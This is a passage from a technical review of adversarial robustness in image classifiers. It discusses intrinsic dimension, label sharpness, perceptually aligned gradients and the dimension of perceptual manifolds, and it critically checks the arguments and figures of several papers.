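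Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies greatly and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak separates the two groups completely but varies much less. Gradient descent overshoots unless its steps are small enough for the direction of greatest variance. With steps that small, learning in another direction is slower by roughly the ratio of the variances. If wing length has 10,000 times the variance of the beak feature, the weight on beaks takes about 10,000 times as many steps to settle as the weight on wing length. Until then, the boundary depends too much on wing length and passes close to animals with ambiguous wing lengths.

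In a two-dimensional version, a network had 100 percent accuracy after 100 passes through the data, but its boundary kept moving away from the data long afterwards. When wing length alone was enough to separate the classes, the boundary settled quickly. The proof of this difference in speed covers linear classifiers and two-layer networks without ReLU. In experiments, ordinary networks became much more robust with very long training or with second-order methods, which adjust the step size to the curvature of the loss in each direction. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, reduced the benefit.

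This seems to contradict the finding that fully trained networks are fragile. Haldar and colleagues reply that the perturbations Frei and colleagues study are about as large as the signal, so a person would notice them. Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images showed that long training can also do harm if some images are mislabelled.

### Does a higher intrinsic dimension help or hurt?

In a second simulation for the cluster model, Haldar and colleagues fixed the ambient dimension D at 2,000 and raised the intrinsic dimension d, and the networks became more robust. Several other results associate a high intrinsic dimension with less robustness, but they hold different quantities fixed.

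| Work | What increases | What stays fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and colleagues | d and the distance between clusters | D and the number of training points | Longer perturbations needed |
| Fawzi and colleagues | d | How far the generator can stretch distances | Sufficient perturbation gets shorter relative to the image |
| Amsaleg and colleagues | Local d | Distance to the nearest neighbour | Less noise needed to change the order of neighbours |
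| Gilmer and colleagues | d and D together | Radii of the spheres and error rate | Errors closer to typical points |
| Madan and colleagues | d and D together | Size of the two cubes | More training data needed |

In the cluster model, each centre has length about √d, so two centres are about √(2d) apart. Raising d from 25 to 100 doubles both this distance and the L2 bound √(d/k)/c, so the network is no more robust relative to the distance between clusters. The change in the gap between the ambient dimension and d contributes almost nothing, since the gap falls only from 1,975 to 1,900.

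These results are therefore consistent, because more dimensions help if each one moves the classes farther apart but can hurt if the overall scale stays the same. A fixed scale is probably the better comparison for photographs, because pixel values are limited to the range from 0 to 1 and distances can't keep growing with d. With the distance between clusters fixed, the bound of Haldar and colleagues doesn't change with d. The concentration results still predict a decline because they assume a given error rate or a boundary that cuts through the data, whereas the clusters in Haldar and colleagues' setting are far enough apart for a classifier to make no errors.

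Salvatore and colleagues also link high dimension to vulnerability, but they measure the dimension of the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, not the dimension of the data.

A direct test would vary only the intrinsic dimension d. One could generate images of limited dimension, as Pope and colleagues did, rescale them to keep the distance between classes constant, then train classifiers on them and attack those classifiers.

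### Comparing collections of images

Another approach is to measure the dimension of existing image collections and compare the robustness of networks trained on them. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, studied seven collections of medical scans and four of ordinary images, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels and trained six network designs on two-class tasks with between 500 and 1,750 images. Within each type of image, test error on unaltered images usually rose with the collection's estimated intrinsic dimension.

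To study robustness, Konz and Mazurowski measured what they call label sharpness, which is 1 divided by the smallest distance between two images with different labels in a sample of 1,000. Medical collections have a typical sharpness of 0.00025, compared with 0.0001 for ordinary images, because a small tumour can change the label of a scan that otherwise looks the same. They proved that, with enough training data, a lower bound on the average distance to an error is inversely proportional to the sharpness.

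They then attacked the networks with the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The loss generally rose more for collections with sharper labels, with correlations ranging from 0.18 for a ResNet-34 at a perturbation size of 8/255 to 0.77 for a ResNet-18 at 1/255. A further collection, of skin photographs, had label sharpness at the upper end of the range for ordinary images. Some networks trained on it fell between the two groups in robustness, and others were about as robust as those trained on ordinary images.

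These correlations come from only eleven collections and may partly reflect other differences between scans and photographs. Medical tasks were harder even without an attack. With 9,250 training images, test losses ranged from 0.08 to 0.18 for two CIFAR-10 classes and from 0.60 to 0.77 for chest X-rays, although both collections have an estimated dimension of about 15 to 17. Konz and Mazurowski say they can't rule out other causes of the difference in test error.

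Label sharpness is also unlikely to limit robustness directly. A value of 0.00025 means the closest two scans with different labels are 4,000 apart. Distances this large are possible only if pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, an attack that changes every value by two steps moves a scan by at most 776, so the attacked scan is still far from any sampled scan of the other class.

The images all have the same number of values, at least 50,000, so differences of a few dozen in the intrinsic dimension d change the dimension gap by less than 0.1 percent. Yet the attacks raised the loss of some networks considerably more than that of others. The gap therefore can't explain why some networks are more vulnerable than others, though its large size may be one reason why all of them are vulnerable.

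## How much of image space a network assigns to each class

The dimension gap is a property of the images, so it is the same for a fragile network and a robust one trained on the same photographs. But the two networks differ in which inputs they classify as a cat, for example. Researchers have studied this difference close to photographs, through the networks' gradients, and across the whole cube of possible images.

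### Gradients that look meaningful to people

The gradient of a class score with respect to the input has one number for every pixel value, so one can display it as a picture. For an ordinary network the picture looks like static, but for an adversarially trained network it often shows the outline of the object, as Tsipras and colleagues noticed in 2019. The difference is easier to see if one follows the gradient, repeatedly changing an image to raise its score for some class. With an ordinary network the result is usually a grainy version of the original, but with an adversarially trained network the image starts to resemble the class.

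Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomized smoothing, a defence that averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that training networks directly to have meaningful gradients made them more robust.

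Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain this with the data manifold. Suppose one adds very faint random noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image. A score f then changes by about ∇f·u, where u is the noise, and the average squared change is σ²|∇f|². If one keeps only the part of the noise that is perpendicular to the manifold, the average is σ²|∇f_off|², where ∇f_off is the perpendicular part of the gradient. The ratio

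|∇f_off|² / |∇f|²

therefore measures two things at once. It is the share of the network's sensitivity to noise that comes from off-manifold directions, and it is the share of the gradient that points off the manifold. A network whose ratio is close to zero is robust off the manifold, and its gradient points from one natural image towards others.

They give two reasons why training for robustness should lower the ratio, although the usual methods treat all directions alike. The first concerns a method that adds a penalty on |∇f|² to the loss, which splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. Shrinking the on-manifold part makes it harder to give different labels to different photographs, while shrinking the off-manifold part has no such drawback. The second comes from linear classifiers, where weight decay removes every weight perpendicular to the data. Melamed and colleagues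 blamed these leftover weights for off-manifold errors.

The best possible classifier should also have gradients of this kind. It would use the true probability of each image within each class, and its score would change only with the parts of an image that carry information about the class. Srinivas and colleagues call these parts the signal and the rest, such as an irrelevant background, the distractor. They proved that this classifier's gradient lies on the manifold of signals, and they suggest that a gradient looks meaningful exactly when it lies on that manifold.

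### Noise on and off the manifold

To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods, each at many strengths. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder and measured how much random noise of a fixed length changed the output. With little or no robust training, off-manifold noise changed the output more than on-manifold noise did. Stronger training reduced the effect of off-manifold noise, while the effect of on-manifold noise stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, the effect of on-manifold noise also fell, and accuracy fell steeply.

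On a standard measure of visual similarity, the networks' gradients were closest to the score of a diffusion model at intermediate strengths, where the networks were accurate and already robust off the manifold. More robust pretrained ImageNet networks also had gradients more similar to the score. In a version of MNIST with a letter A added to each image as a distractor, an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the A than to noise on the digit. The difference was smaller in an ordinary network.

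These results support the off-manifold account, but random noise of a fixed length can understate how vulnerable a network is off the manifold. Suppose the manifold has 128 dimensions, as in Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, and 90 percent of the gradient's squared length lies off it. Random off-manifold noise spreads over 2,944 directions, most of which barely affect the output, so its average squared effect is only about 40 percent of that of on-manifold noise. The network therefore appears more robust off the manifold than on it. Yet an attacker who follows the gradient has three times as much effect per unit of length off the manifold as on it. The networks in the middle range may therefore still have most of their adversarial directions off the manifold.

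Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) still relies on their account to justify using adversarially trained networks to measure image similarity.

### Slicing the cube

A gradient describes a network only near one image. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) studied the whole set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with confidence above some threshold, usually 50 percent. To estimate the set's dimension, they cut image space with random flat slices. In a three-dimensional room, a random line and a random plane almost always meet because their dimensions add up to 3, while two random lines almost never meet because theirs add up to only 2. Similarly, if image space has D dimensions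 and a slice needs at least k dimensions to hit the set reliably, the set's effective dimension is about D − k.

Each slice passed through a training image from a class other than the target, and gradient descent searched the slice for an input that the network assigned to the target class. On CIFAR-10, slices of very low dimension were enough to find one, so every class had an effective dimension above 3,000 out of 3,072.

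This measure depends on the set's size relative to its distance from the starting image, so a large or nearby set counts as high-dimensional. Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional classes were more robust to random noise and other common kinds of image damage. They didn't test adversarial attacks in this comparison. Dimension was also higher with larger training sets and wider networks, and lower with training on random labels. Averaging the answers of several networks was an exception, since it improved performance but lowered the dimension.

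### Perceptual manifolds

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the slicing study, proposed that adversarial examples exist because a network's perceptual manifolds have too many dimensions. The perceptual manifold for a class is the set of all inputs in the cube that the network assigns to that class with more than 90 percent confidence. They argue that if the perceptual manifold for "cat" extends through almost all of image space, every picture of a dog is close to it. Training can change the dimension of a perceptual manifold, but not the ambient or intrinsic dimension of the image data.

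To sample a perceptual manifold, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly move it in the direction that raises the class's probability, clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1, until the confidence passes the threshold. They use up to a million such samples to compute the participation ratio and a TwoNN estimate, which they treat as a lower bound.

| Network | D | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs | TwoNN, network | TwoNN, photographs |
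|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 3,072 | about 3,000 | 10 | at least 500 | 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | 10 | at least 150 | 24 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, room and scene prompts, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | over 135,000 | 20 | at least 3,450 | 45 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, ordinary training | 150,528 | over 130,000 | 20 | – | – |

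Salvatore and colleagues call the difference between networks and photographs exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have a lower participation ratio, although nobody had trained them to lower it. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

CLIP measures how well an image matches a text instead of sorting images into fixed classes, so the researchers accepted images with a similarity of at least 0.6. Real photographs reach only about 0.3 with a short description, and white noise about 0.25. The set for "a photo of a bedroom" therefore leaves out ordinary photographs of bedrooms, and the samples from it all look like static. The researchers also tested the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" as a control. Its dimension was statistically indistinguishable from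 that of real descriptions, so the measured dimension of a CLIP prompt has little to do with what the prompt means.

Samples from most of the 18 networks look like static as well. The exceptions come from the lowest-dimensional classes in the most robust networks. One network with 71 percent robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80 for those classes. Another, with 60 percent robust accuracy, produced a recognisable dog and horse, with participation ratios of 307 and 289.

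Earlier researchers used nearly the same sampling procedure to show that robust networks have meaningful gradients, so recognisable samples are expected. Even for the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples vary overlap with those of photographs only slightly more than they would by chance, so a low participation ratio doesn't mean that a network has found the right directions.

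### The distance to an ellipsoid

To connect dimension with closeness, Salvatore and colleagues replace the perceptual manifold with a solid ellipsoid of d dimensions, centred at a random point of the cube. The expected squared distance from another random point is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the squared distance in the D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks, which is 1/6 for each direction, as between any two random points. The second term is the distance that remains along the ellipsoid's own directions. A typical point is √(d/6) from the centre in these directions, and the ellipsoid reaches about R of the way.

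The researchers drew the radii evenly from the range 6 to 30, which makes R² equal to 372 and R about 19.3.

| d | First term | Second term | Squared distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510 | 0 | 510 | 22.6 |
| 250 | 470 | 0 | 470 | 21.7 |
| 3,000 | 12 | 9 | 21 | 4.6 |
| 3,072 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 3.3 |

They report about 500 for low dimensions, which agrees with the formula, but about 50 for the full dimension, which doesn't. The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which gives the short radii too little weight. A calculation that keeps the radii unequal gives about 52.

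A squared distance of 50 is far below the 512 between two random points but large for an adversarial perturbation, since the usual limit of 8/255 allows a squared length of only about 3.

The radii also matter more than the argument suggests. When the ellipsoid has the full dimension, the first term vanishes and the ellipsoid's size alone determines the distance. A solid ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, yet its squared distance from a random point is about 468, nearly as much as for a ten-dimensional ellipsoid. The chosen radii are also too large. Salvatore and colleagues picked them to match the estimated volume of the ordinary network's perceptual manifold, but an ellipsoid with these radii has about 10²⁷⁵ times the volume of the whole cube. A ball with the same volume as the cube has a radius of 13.4 and a squared distance of about 85 from a random point.

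The perceptual manifolds of the classes also cannot each fill most of the cube. No input can have over 90 percent confidence for two classes, so the manifolds don't overlap, and with ten classes each takes up at most a tenth of the cube on average. They can all still pass close to every photograph, but finding out whether they do requires measuring distances on real networks.

### Measured distances

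Salvatore and colleagues measured the squared distance between each noise image and the point where the ascent stopped. It was close to zero for the networks with the highest participation ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest. These figures are upper bounds, because the ascent doesn't necessarily take the shortest path, and the highest are probably too high. A photograph whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 around middle grey has an expected squared distance from random noise of 3,072 × (1/12 + 1/16), or 448. If a robust network is over 90 percent confident about even one such photograph, the true squared distance to its perceptual manifold is at most about 448.

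Robust accuracy is measured on photographs, so the researchers repeated the measurement for the class "truck", starting from photographs of other classes instead of noise. These distances were consistently a little shorter than those from noise but correlated strongly with them, so the ranking of the networks by distance isn't specific to noise.

But these distances are a poor guide to the size of a successful attack. The most robust networks misclassify more than a quarter of test photographs under perturbations with a squared length of at most 3, although their perceptual manifolds appear to be hundreds away. An attacker only has to make some wrong class more probable than the right one, which is much easier than reaching 90 percent confidence in one particular class.

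### What the participation ratio measures here

Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold has dimension D. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so if it is 95 percent for some image, it stays above 90 percent throughout a small D-dimensional ball around that image. The set of images that a person would call a cat also has dimension D, because a cat under very faint noise is still a cat. Salvatore and colleagues compare all the images a network confidently assigns to a class with a collection of photographs, which contains only a small part of the images a person would assign to that class.

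Faint noise can't explain the whole difference, at least in the participation ratio. If photographs have a participation ratio of 10 and the same pixel spread of 0.25, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 51 brightness steps, raises the ratio only to about 27. TwoNN is more sensitive to noise because it depends on the distances between close neighbours.

Starting the ascent from noise is a bigger problem, because a million images of pure noise have a participation ratio of about 3,063 without any network involved. In a fragile network, the ascent passes the threshold after a tiny change, so the samples are still almost pure noise and their ratio has to be close to 3,063. The starting noise matters less in a robust network, where the ascent changes the images much more.

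To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that every network changes the noise only along the same ten directions, by different amounts, and that pixel values are not clipped.

| Average squared length of the change | Participation ratio of the samples |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2,951 |
| 50 | 335 |
| 600 | 20 |

The participation ratio falls by a factor of almost 150 even though each network uses ten directions. A lower ratio may therefore mean only that the ascent had to cover a longer distance. This also makes the correlation between dimension and distance weak support for the theory, because both numbers come from the same paths.

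The confidence threshold adds to the difference between networks. On ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues lowered it to 80 percent, but robust networks typically assign only 60 to 70 percent confidence to photographs they classify correctly, compared with 85 percent or more for many ordinary networks. The ascent in a robust network therefore has to reach a higher confidence than most real photographs do. The sampling method also varied, because the ascent more often needed added noise or momentum to succeed in robust networks.

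More samples wouldn't remove these effects. On CIFAR-10, the participation ratios had levelled off by a million samples, and the TwoNN estimates kept rising but preserved the order of the networks. Starting the ascent from photographs would be more informative, but the researchers report only distances for that case. The slicing method of Fort and colleagues starts from photographs and doesn't depend on how samples spread out. It gave over 3,000 dimensions for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, which is better evidence that their classes can be reached in almost every direction. But it doesn't support the correlation with robustness, because in that study higher dimension went with more robustness to noise. The 2026 paper doesn't cite the earlier result or explain the difference.

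### Whether robustness requires a low dimension

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become adversarially robust unless their perceptual manifolds shrink to roughly the dimension of human concepts. But one of their own networks has 43 percent robust accuracy, compared with zero for an ordinary network, even though its participation ratios range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The figure for frogs is about the same as for the ordinary network, so a network can be considerably more robust with almost no reduction in measured dimension.

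The requirement can't hold strictly, because adding one rule to a robust network can break it. Suppose the rule labels an input "cat" with full confidence if neighbouring pixel values differ by more than 0.3 on average. In random noise the average difference is 0.33, so the ascent for "cat" stops before its first step. The participation ratio, which depends mostly on the network's outputs on noise, is then about 3,063. Photographs are much smoother, and a perturbation of 8/255 can raise the average difference by at most 0.063. The rule therefore applies to an attacked photograph only if the original's average difference was above 0.237. Robust accuracy, which depends on the network's outputs very close to photographs, stays practically the same.

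Trained networks don't have such a rule, and among them low dimension and robustness may well go together. Adversarial training makes class scores change more slowly around photographs. If the scores also change more slowly around static, the ascent from noise has farther to go and the participation ratio falls, even if the lower ratio doesn't contribute to robustness. To test whether it does, one would have to train networks for lower dimension without using adversarial examples, then measure their robust accuracy.
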